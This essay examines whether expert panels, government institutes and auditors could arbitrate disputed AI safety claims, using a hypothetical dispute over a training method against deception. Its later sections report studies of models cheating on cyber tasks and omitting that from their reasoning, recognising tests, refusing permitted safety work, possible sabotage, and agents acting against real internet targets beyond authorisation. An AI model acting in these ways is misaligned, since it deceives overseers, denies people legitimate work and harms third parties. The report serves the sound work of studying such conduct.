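# Independent scientific bodies as arbiters of disputed AI safety claims

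## The disputed claims and the bodies that might settle them

Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level, make public claims about how safe their models are and how well their safety methods work. Rival companies, governments and customers usually cannot check these claims themselves. One proposed remedy is independent assessment by a government institute, an expert panel or a private organisation. Assessors of all three kinds already exist, but it is much less clear whether any of them could act as an arbiter, meaning an assessor whose verdict the disputing companies treat as settling the question.

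### A claim and a doubter

In a hypothetical case, developer A announces a new training method that it says stops its models from deceiving their overseers. In A's own tests, models trained the ordinary way misreported their work in 8% of runs, and models trained the new way did so in less than 1%. Developer B sells a competing model. To adopt the method, B would have to retrain that model, delay its next release by three months and pay for the extra computing. B does not believe A's result, or at least not enough to accept the delay and expense.

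A's method is an alignment technique, a way of training or designing an AI system that aims to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers need such techniques because they don't write a model's behaviour line by line. The model learns it in training, first from huge quantities of text and then from feedback that rewards some outputs over others, and the result is not always what the developers wanted. For example, a model rewarded for finished work may report that a program passed its tests when it never ran them. A's method might reward the model for admitting failure and penalise it for each false report that overseers catch. Because false reports that nobody catches go unpenalised, the training could make the model more honest or leave it about as dishonest as before and harder to catch, and either outcome would produce A's figures.

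So B has a technical reason for doubt, and A's motives give it another. A gains if customers and regulators come to see its models as the honest ones, and also if a competitor loses three months. These incentives are a problem even without fraud. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, describes a structural conflict of interest inside developers, which compete on capability and speed while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. Safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their checks or sign off early.

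B also cannot see the evidence. A has good reasons to keep it private, since the method is valuable and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. But B then sees little more than two numbers, and cannot tell whether A ran one set of tests or twenty. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information from developers rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or lets an outsider tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

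Publication would not end the argument, because A and B have no agreed test for deception. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) observes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Careful testers can partly work around this for many properties, but it makes tests for deception nearly useless, because a deceptive model is the most likely to pass falsely. B can always reply that A's models behaved well because they recognised the test.

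B also has a stake in the dispute, because it doesn't have to retrain anything as long as it doubts the claim. Outsiders can't easily tell whether B's doubt is honest or just convenient, and B's own staff may struggle to tell too.

### What an outside check can establish

People who call for "independent testing" of a claim like A's may have quite different activities in mind.

| Activity | What the assessor takes in | What a reader may conclude |
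|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A particular model's behaviour under set conditions | What that model did under those conditions |
| Scientific assessment | Published research, which experts read and weigh | What the research shows so far, and how sure the experts are of it |
| Audit | A company's records, systems and practices, including non-public information | Whether the company's claims are accurate or its practices meet a standard, to some level of confidence |
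| Certification | Evidence about a product or practice, set against a defined standard | That it meets the standard, so that others may rely on it without repeating the check |

Usage varies. Brundage and colleagues call any measurement or analysis of a model or its developer an "evaluation", and they use "assessment" for nearly any attempt to learn about the properties of either. They also have a useful word for what B wants, "verification", which means checking whether one specific claim is true.

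An evaluation alone would not verify A's claim. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes independent evaluations as giving a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. Suppose an assessor tests A's newest model on a thousand tasks and finds three false reports. This result wouldn't show that the new method caused the good behaviour, because A may have changed many other things in the same training run. It also wouldn't show that the method would have the same effect on B's model. To isolate the effect, the assessor needs at least two models that differ only in the method, and at first only A can supply them.

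A scientific assessment, by contrast, can address general questions, such as what is known about deception and whether methods of this family tend to work. But it draws on published research, and A has published nothing, so an expert panel might have no basis for assessing A's figures of 8 and 1.

An audit gives the assessor access to the private evidence. It could establish that A ran the tests it described, obtained the results it announced and withheld no worse ones. The weight this deserves depends on how much the auditor had to rely on A's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information the company provides, and at the top level they can rule out material deception by the company. As of January 2026, they judged the upper two levels not yet feasible. They also warn that a conclusion can become misleading within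 days or weeks as the company changes its systems. No level of assurance by itself ensures that A's tests measure deception. A may have honestly reported the results of tests that don't, and an auditor who checked only the honesty of the report would pass it.

B's customers would probably like certification best, but it is the furthest off. A certificate needs a defined standard, and a standard for "does not deceive its overseers" needs a test that people trust. The AI Security Institute wrote in its early period, before February 2025, that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify systems as safe. That opinion is old for such a fast-moving field, but the problem of models recognising tests has grown since then, so the main obstacle to certifying a claim about deception seems to remain.

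A and B therefore need both an audit of A's existing evidence and new evaluations. The assessor would compare models trained with and without the method, using a test that both companies accepted before anyone knew the results. At least one pair of models should come from B. A scientific assessment could help choose the test. Certification would have to wait until the test had proved reliable in repeated use.

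### Why a correct verdict may not be enough

Even if an assessor does all of this and correctly concludes that the method works, B may still reject that conclusion. Research on science advice helps to explain why. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues studied how scientific information did or didn't reach decision makers in American water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that information has to be salient, credible and legitimate in the eyes of its audience. The idea is best known from the same group's 2003 journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, which found that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they increase salience, credibility and legitimacy together.

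Salience is the relevance of information to the choices someone faces, and it includes timing. If the assessor tested the method on small models and B trains very large ones, B can fully accept the verdict and still not act on it. The same is true if the verdict arrives a week after B has finished its training run.

Credibility is whether the audience perceives the information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. As Cash and colleagues describe, people often cannot evaluate technical findings themselves, so they rely on proxies: the process, who took part, and whether the organisation has been right before. B's engineers are better placed than most audiences to evaluate the findings, but if A's evidence stays confidential, they too must rely on proxies. A new assessor has no track record. Where the science is uncertain, those who dislike a finding's implications will point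 to the uncertainty, and B has reason to do so because it has three months at stake.

Legitimacy concerns whether the audience sees the process as fair, meaning that it is unbiased and takes the audience's own concerns and circumstances into account. If A proposed the test, paid for it and read the draft, while B first heard of it on the day of publication, B has a complaint about the process that good data will not resolve, even if the assessor behaved impeccably.

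A shortfall on any one of the three can be enough to keep sound work from having influence. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity were the main audience for the Global Biodiversity Assessment, an international review from the 1990s, but they largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions it addressed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) initially put credibility first, with peer review and careful vetting of participants, but participants from developing countries questioned the lack of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. Cash and colleagues use both cases to argue against the common belief among scientists that credibility alone is enough to make a finding influential.

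An assessor also cannot simply maximise all three, because improving one can damage another. Involving B in the design of the test would make the result more relevant to B and the process fairer to it. But it could also make the test look like a bargain between two companies, and a regulator or a third developer might then trust it less. The three qualities depend on the audience, so the same verdict can satisfy A but not B. People judge information more favourably when others already accept it, so if developers C and D adopted the method on the strength of the verdict, B would find it harder to keep refusing.

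This may only partly carry over to AI companies. The 2003 paper draws on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later article on volcano warnings. But the work comes from environment and development, where the typical audience was a farmer, a water manager or a government. Those audiences had interests too, sometimes strong ones, but few would have given a named competitor an advantage by agreeing, as B would. The three conditions look necessary for B's acceptance, but they may not be sufficient, because B could find a verdict relevant, sound and fair and still decide it is better off ignoring it.

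They also don't measure whether the answer is correct. An arbiter has to get the answer right and get it accepted, which are separate problems. For example, an assessor could approve a useless method through a process that everyone found timely, expert and fair, and A and B might both accept the result.

### The existing bodies

No body has the established role of deciding between A and B. Several do related work, and proposals for an arbiter usually start from one of them.

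Two government institutes test models directly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation in the British science and technology department with more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) recorded. Its present name follows the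 wording of a September 2026 executive order that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises.

Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has ten members, including the European Union, and completed its first guidance on good testing practice in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

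Other bodies summarise research. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, synthesises evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its writers have full discretion over the content and make no policy recommendations. The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members took up their posts in February 2026 and elected Bengio as one of two co-chairs. The UN's *FAQ* describes the panel's main task as an annual assessment of existing research outside the military domain, and says the panel cannot set rules or enforce standards. People often cite the IPCC, which has summarised climate research for governments since 1988, as the model for both.

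The remaining bodies are private assessors. METR, an American non-profit, tests what frontier models can do on their own. Apollo Research focuses on deceptive behaviour, the subject of A's claim, and AVERI, where Brundage works, promotes auditing of AI companies. Private assessors typically examine non-public material under one-off contracts with the developer, on terms that outsiders rarely see.

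## Expert panels that summarise published research

Suppose A and B take their dispute to an expert panel, which reads published research but runs no tests and inspects no company's records. The usual model for such a panel is the IPCC. The two AI panels, one behind the *International AI Safety Report* and the other at the United Nations, follow that model only loosely, and the differences affect what a company in B's position could take from their reports.

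### How the IPCC produces a report

The IPCC's members are governments, and their representatives meet as the Panel. Scientists write the reports. Governments control the start and end of the process, and scientists control most of the work in between.

Work begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. The Panel then decides whether to produce the report and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Politics can therefore shape the report before any chapter is written. *Governmental approval*, a study of governments' role in the IPCC, notes that some governments have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", partly because oil producers hoped to steer the discussion away from the main cause of warming.

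Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors. The elected officers of each working group choose from these nominees and may add other experts whose publications they know. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), the author teams should reflect the range of scientific views and world regions, and include both newcomers and experienced authors.

IPCC authors write a first draft, relying as far as possible on peer-reviewed work. They must describe any minority view that has significant scientific support, along with the arguments for it. Outside experts then get at least six weeks, and normally eight, to comment. The authors revise the draft and send it to experts and governments for at least another eight weeks of review. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who cannot have written or reviewed the material they oversee. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes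 the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses, so anyone can look up the reply to a particular objection.

In the last stage, governments "accept" the long report, which means they regard it as comprehensive, objective and balanced. Acceptance involves no line-by-line discussion between scientists and governments, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024). But they "approve" the Summary for Policymakers line by line, consulting the lead authors to keep it consistent with the chapters. *Politics of approval*, an account of the approval sessions, describes them as the last opportunity to contain or elevate the implications of the science. Governments often receive the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens.

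The arrangement is a trade. Governments gain influence over the most widely read pages, and in return they put their names to them.

### How sure are the authors?

A panel also needs a consistent way to express doubt. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales for this.

One scale expresses confidence in a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They give the most weight to several independent lines of good evidence that point the same way. They separately rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. One rating can be high while the other is low, because specialists may agree about something that few people have studied, or disagree about what a large number of experiments mean.

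Together the ratings form a grid of nine boxes, and authors use a finding's place in the grid to judge their confidence in it, from "very low" to "very high". Two findings in the same box can receive different confidence levels, though more evidence and more agreement should generally mean more confidence. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report those two ratings without assigning a confidence level.

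The other scale expresses probability:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Authors should use these terms only when they have high or very high confidence in the finding. They also shouldn't write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

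Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups of experts tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so they suggest that each author write down an individual estimate before the discussion starts. They also ask authors to include a "traceable account" in the chapter that describes how they weighed the evidence, so that a sceptical reader can find the step they disagree with.

### What a panel could say about A's method

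The guidance note advises authors to consider rating a finding separately from any finding it depends on. This advice applies to A's claim, which depends on whether A's test detects deception. The ratings below are illustrative, and a real panel might dispute any of them.

| Statement | Evidence | Agreement | What the panel could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against false reports lowers the rate that testers observe | Medium | Medium | Medium confidence |
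| A lower observed rate means less deception, even where nobody checks | Limited | Low | The two ratings, with no confidence level |
| A's method cut A's own rate from 8% to under 1% | None published | Cannot be rated | No finding |
| A's method would work on B's model | None published | Cannot be rated | No finding |

The first two rows draw on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio and colleagues review attempts to reduce behaviour that evades oversight. Early results show that these attempts reduce the behaviour but don't eliminate it. Penalising it can also produce models whose outputs evade the monitoring instead of doing what the developers intended. The report also describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them more accurate. A's figures would look much the same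 if this had happened to A's models.

No likelihood term would be appropriate for the second row. Under the guidance note, authors should withhold even a confidence level when a quantity is ambiguous or hard to measure, and deception that a model hides from its testers closely fits that description.

A could try to fill the two empty rows by sending the panel its private results. The IPCC's rules allow authors to use unpublished material if they can justify it and reviewers can see it on request. But a wide range of experts reviews IPCC drafts, and a similar AI panel would presumably want reviewers from rival developers. A would then have to show its evidence to people like B's engineers, which it wanted to avoid.

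The panel's verdict would leave the dispute largely unresolved, because Company A could accurately quote the first row in its advertising and Company B could accurately quote the second to its board. But the panel would still narrow the argument. The companies might find they agree about the observed rates and disagree only about what the rates mean, which a second group could test with an experiment.

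### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for this series of reports. The second edition, published in February 2026, covers evidence from before December 2025. More than 30 people wrote it, most of them from universities, research institutes and non-profits. Bengio chaired the report, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, ran the secretariat.

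Twenty-nine countries, including China, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who gave "technical feedback only". The writers also took comments from senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They incorporated feedback where they thought it appropriate, and the Chair is ultimately responsible for the text.

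No government could therefore strike out a sentence, as it might try to do in an IPCC approval session. The drawback is that no government has committed itself to the text, which carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

Bengio and colleagues write that AI alignment in general "remains an open scientific problem", and they identify a serious weakness in nearly every method they review. Training on human feedback effectively teaches models useful behaviour, but if developers push too hard for human approval, the models can become deceptive or sycophantic. Reading a model's written reasoning helps overseers spot flaws, unless training has taught the model to produce harmless-looking reasoning. Monitoring a model's internal computations for signs of deception is efficient, but current methods are unreliable. Mathematical proofs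 of safety do not yet scale to large models. Bengio and colleagues therefore favour several layers of safeguards over reliance on any one.

These judgements are in ordinary prose, with no confidence levels for the individual methods. A reader learns that a method is "effective" and that it has problems, but can't easily tell without checking the references whether "effective" rests on two experiments or fifty.

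The United States supported the first edition but not the 2026 one. It commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version, as Bengio confirmed at publication, and it is not on the list of nominating countries. It was unclear whether American officials objected to the content or were pulling back from international agreements in general. The country had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before.

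### The UN panel

American opposition was more open at the United Nations. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in August 2025 (Minkara, 2026). In February 2026, the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, with the United States voting against. Two of the members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are nevertheless from the United States. All members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity.

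Governments do not approve this panel's wording. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls the findings a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. This allows 40 people to agree on a report, but readers cannot tell who disagreed about what. If the report had a sentence on A's method, B could not tell whether the panel's machine learning specialists supported it or had been outvoted by colleagues from other fields.

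The preliminary report ranges from education and jobs to child safety and human rights, so it has less room for technical safety methods than Bengio's series. Its most relevant finding is that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. The panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions. A and B could each cite these findings against the other.

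The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, and the panel will issue shorter thematic briefs on fast-moving topics.

### Two panels with one chair

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. If both bodies one day endorsed a method like A's, the two endorsements might not be independent.

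How strongly agreement between two panels supports a method depends on whether they could have made different mistakes. Suppose each panel would wrongly endorse a useless method one time in ten. If their errors were unrelated, both would endorse it only one time in a hundred, so their agreement would be strong evidence. If the panels had the same members and read the same papers, both would endorse it nearly one time in ten, and the second endorsement would add almost nothing.

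The real panels fall somewhere in between. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are members of the UN panel and were also senior advisers to the Safety Report. Both bodies depend largely on the same published research. They also share some vocabulary. Bengio and colleagues use their own term, "evidence dilemma", for the choice between acting too early and waiting too long for proof, and the UN panel's report uses the same term five months later.

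However, Bengio is the only member of the UN panel who also helped write the Safety Report. He has one of the panel's 40 votes, and many of the other members work on subjects far from AI safety, so it would be unfair to treat the UN report as his.

Bengio's views are well known, though. When the UN report came out, he said that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities grow. If his views influence either report, they probably make it more doubtful about safety methods. If both panels shared that caution, it would mean more if they both endorsed A's method and less if they both declined to. Readers who think Bengio is too pessimistic will also discount both bodies, whatever the other members think. The two panels would be better placed to judge a claim that rivals dispute if they had different leaders.

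### Does AI need its own IPCC?

Calls for an IPCC for AI came before either panel had published a full report. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI to bring experts together and build scientific consensus. The commission would be modelled on the IPCC, the equivalent body for biodiversity, and the panel that assesses ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol. The suggested topics included the effects of regulation and the dangerous capabilities of advanced systems, but not whether a particular company's training method works.

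In 2024, Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis discussed how the planned UN panel should operate. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), they recommended that it report on benefits as well as risks, to engage as many countries as possible, and involve policymakers much as the IPCC does. Many other researchers wanted to continue Bengio's narrower series on advanced AI.

Most features of an IPCC for AI now exist. The UN panel covers benefits and risks for a wide audience, and the Safety Report concentrates on the most capable systems. The main feature still missing is government approval of the text, so a proposal for an IPCC for AI is now mainly a proposal to add that.

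Approval would take time, and slowness is already the IPCC's weak point. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a proposal to give the job to a leading machine learning conference, counts six IPCC assessment reports in 37 years. Governments can even delay agreement on the schedule. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that at a session in late 2025, governments again failed to agree on when the next reports should appear. Some wanted them in time for a 2028 review of climate action, and others wanted more time to read the drafts.

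The minimum review periods alone, six weeks for experts and eight for governments, would be too long for A and B. They total fourteen weeks, slightly more than the three-month delay that B is trying to avoid. The technology also changes during a review. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks become three to eight times longer in a year, and evidence about one generation of models may be of little use in judging the next.

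The two AI panels publish short updates, which partly solve the problem of keeping up with the field. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could not keep up, and their team published two updates between the first and second editions. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) covered safeguards and described their overall effectiveness as uncertain. Such updates are feasible largely because no government has to approve them. A panel that adopted the IPCC's approval process would probably lose much of this speed.

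The panels' reliance on published work seems a more basic limit than their slow publication cycle. Even if they issued an extra update each month, they would have nothing to report about A's experiment, because its evidence is private.

Panels also tend to write cautiously, and often they should. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of Bengio's series, had 75 contributing experts and often avoided confident views because a scientific consensus was still forming. But a statement that the evidence is limited helps whichever company prefers to do nothing, which here is B.

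The AI panels' caution would be more useful if they expressed it in the IPCC's vocabulary. A research funder who reads "limited evidence, low agreement" can conclude that more experiments are needed, whereas "robust evidence, low agreement" suggests that experts are interpreting the same results differently. The panels should probably adopt these terms, and could do so without copying anything else from the IPCC.

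A government that has agreed to a finding line by line will find it awkward to dismiss later, a benefit that speed and clear wording cannot provide. But in AI this benefit depends on a few countries. According to the UN panel, American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models, and the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. The United States declined to back one of the existing panels and voted against the other. An approval process might give it a reason to take part, since it could then contest the wording. It might equally refuse to attend, or attend and weaken every sentence its companies disliked.

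*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a 2026 workshop found an IPCC-like structure appealing but expected it to face commercial and geopolitical pressure, because frontier developers have strong incentives to play down the risks of their systems. The body would need to be insulated from that pressure without losing the legitimacy that comes from broad participation. The report treats this as a political design problem at least as much as a technical one.

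In the dispute between A and B, the benefit of approval looks small even if the politics go well. Approval commits governments, and B is a company, so B would be affected only if a government turned the finding into a rule or a condition of sale. The case for approval is much stronger when the purpose is a treaty, because governments must then negotiate from the same facts.

### Why a summary cannot serve as a certificate

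Even if the panels overcame all these difficulties and stated with high confidence that training methods like A's reduce deception, this would not certify A's models, because the finding would cover a family of methods rather than A's in particular. B's customers might still mistake it for a seal of approval.

If researchers have published trials of ten such methods and nine worked, the panel's statement would be fair, but A's method could still be the one that failed. The true success rate may also be lower than nine in ten, since developers have little reason to publish their failures. Even if A's method had worked in a published trial, A might have changed it since, or applied it carelessly to its newest model. The panel could not detect this because it examines only papers, not the model itself.

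A certifier also has to decide in advance what counts as a pass. This includes setting an acceptable false pass rate, which is the probability of approving a technique that does not work. A low rate protects users but means rejecting more techniques that work. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors that they can frame a finding to avoid false positives or to avoid false negatives, and that the choice affects which information they emphasise. A panel can describe both kinds of error and leave the reader to choose, but a certifier has to pick a threshold and apply it to every applicant, including A's competitors.

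According to the disclaimer in the UN panel's report, information about specific companies or products does not imply that the United Nations endorses or recommends them, so the customers are wrong to read the report as an endorsement. Somebody has to test A's models to learn whether A's method is one of the nine or the tenth.

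## Government institutes that test models

Unlike the panels, government institutes can run tests on a developer's model. Much of their testing measures capability, such as whether a model can break into a computer network. A's claim is about what a model does when it has a chance to mislead people, which is harder to measure because a test has to show whether the model will do something, not only whether it can. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) called tests of this kind "still nascent" in *Investigating models for misalignment*, from November 2025.

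UK AISI has nevertheless published several tests for misbehaviour and an account of a serious failure in its own testing. These publications give a fair idea of what A and B could expect from a government institute.

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5) and OpenAI's GPT-5. Newer models have replaced all four, and UK AISI published an update to its method in April 2026, but the case study shows clearly how an institute tests for hidden misconduct.

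Each model played a research assistant inside a frontier developer, helping to change, improve or monitor an AI model, for example by writing training data that would make the model less inclined to preserve itself. The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether the assistant acted alone or with a user, and whether it was working on itself or another model. Souly and colleagues grouped the scenarios into five sets, some about safety and others with ordinary goals such as better mathematics, to see which features changed the assistant's behaviour.

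The test simulated work inside Anthropic. Another AI model, called the evaluator, played the user and made up the outputs of the assistant's tools. If the assistant refused a task or said it might be in a test, the evaluator could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.

Sabotage meant doing the work badly in a way that generally left the subject model less changed than the researchers wanted, or closer to the assistant's own values. An AI grader read the transcripts and flagged a small share. Staff reviewed some of the flagged transcripts and confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models. They judged every one they reviewed to be a false alarm, mostly because the assistant had given reasonable grounds for a choice that wasn't the best one.

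A finding of no sabotage is more reassuring the more runs it is based on, but Souly and colleagues report percentages without giving the total number of runs. If an assessor sees no sabotage in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That limit is about 3% after 100 clean runs and 0.1% after 3,000. Without the total, readers cannot tell which of these cases the study is closer to.

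It is also unclear how well the grader would detect real sabotage. Souly and colleagues found it hard to tune without confirmed cases, so they relied on human reviewers. If those reviewers mainly read flagged transcripts, they would have seen little of what the grader missed. One remedy is to plant a known fault in a model and see whether the test finds it. UK AISI has done something similar for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). In December 2025 it published a comparison of ten detection methods, tested in an "auditing game" in which one team hides a fault and another looks for it.

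Refusals complicated the results further. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 frequently declined safety tasks, sometimes on the grounds that an AI system shouldn't help to train itself. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help one of the institute's researchers format the scenario descriptions for this study. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. An open refusal isn't sabotage, because the overseer knows about it, but a model that declines a task also has no chance to sabotage it, so frequent refusals leave fewer informative runs. Refusals could also make A's figures look better, since a model that declines more work has fewer opportunities to misreport it.

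### Could the models tell that it was a test?

To test how realistic their simulation was, Souly and colleagues took records of UK AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They summarised the tasks in those records, ran them again in the simulation, and asked models to pick out the simulated records. For these everyday tasks, most models did no better than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time.

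The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests, because models often noted that the situation was more sensitive than ordinary work. Souly and colleagues think some of this may be unavoidable. They argue that models given equally sensitive tasks in real use would be just as suspicious, so the test would still represent real behaviour. This is reasonable if a model's suspicion depends only on how sensitive the task is, but the argument is weaker for a model that waits to sabotage work until it is confident that nobody is testing it.

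The study also counted how often models raised the possibility, without prompting, that they were being tested. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but UK AISI could read the full reasoning of only the Anthropic models, so any comparison of the two companies on this measure partly reflects how much access each gave the institute.

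Souly and colleagues call their results "initial evidence against" the pre-release Opus 4.5 having tendencies that would add to the risk of sabotage. They warn that "it is possible that we would not catch a model" that had them, because it might act only when it was sure of escaping detection. They also list the limited range of scenarios and the problem of models recognising tests as limitations. A company in A's position could quote the first statement in its advertising, but it would be misleading to leave out the warning.

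B would probably also object if A's own tool and model had run the test that cleared A. UK AISI built its simulation on Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, and used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 as the evaluator, although Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models under test. These were sensible technical choices, and Souly and colleagues say they picked the evaluator that worked best in early trials, but B would still have grounds to complain.

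### Cheating on cyber tasks

UK AISI's work on cheating produced much less comfortable results. Its July 2026 paper, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, defines cheating as taking an action outside a task's scope, or against its explicit rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. The models had to find a hidden sequence of characters in a simulated computer system, and searching the internet for the solution, for example, counted as cheating.

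All five models attempted to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rate for each over 475 runs. The ranges in the last column below come from a simple calculation that uses those figures and assumes the runs are independent.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 11–17% |
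| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 10–16% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 9–14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 7–12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 5–10% |

Chance could easily explain the differences between neighbouring rows, but probably not the gap between the top and bottom ones. UK AISI describes all the rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that counted the attempts may have missed some.

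Asking the models directly was not a reliable alternative. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often left it out of their written reasoning. A's method might reward a model for admitting failure, and such training might change what models admit more than how they behave. An assessor therefore could not judge the method by asking A's models whether they had behaved well.

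UK AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially affect the behaviour. This seems plausible, and it is about as close as the study comes to judging alignment techniques. But the five models differ in many ways besides their alignment training, so the table can't show whether any technique helped, or which one.

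The institute's staff manually review transcripts for cheating for every capability result it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. It acknowledges that its methods may become less effective as models improve. It also notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by the non-profit METR, and that pressure to test quickly could leave assessors too little time for these checks.

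### A failure in the institute's own testing

Days after UK AISI published these results, AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations took unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations on the live internet. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

The report gives a mixed picture of the institute's competence. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of a security alert on 28 July. But the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring because the institute had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. The institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

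Some of the test prompts were also faulty. In a number of runs, the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. A week earlier, in its work on cheating, the institute had disclosed another misconfigured evaluation, which was impossible to solve and had triggered a security alert. Errors like these would be a serious problem in a test of A's method. An impossible task makes misreporting more likely, so a model's measured rate could rise for reasons unrelated to its training.

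The institute's candour was more impressive. It named the models involved, notified GitHub and other affected parties, and asked METR for an independent review. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. Its incident report calls the institute "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and presents the discovery as the kind it exists to make. That is generous, since the evaluation had no monitoring that could have caught the problem sooner. Still, few organisations would volunteer so much about their own mistakes, and B would have better grounds for trusting an assessor that did.

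UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity. By then it had added real-time monitoring, tightened controls on internet access, and reassessed how it designed its tests. It continued some testing during the pause and published results from a simulated evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. But if A and B had been waiting for one of the paused tests, the pause would have delayed them by about two months.

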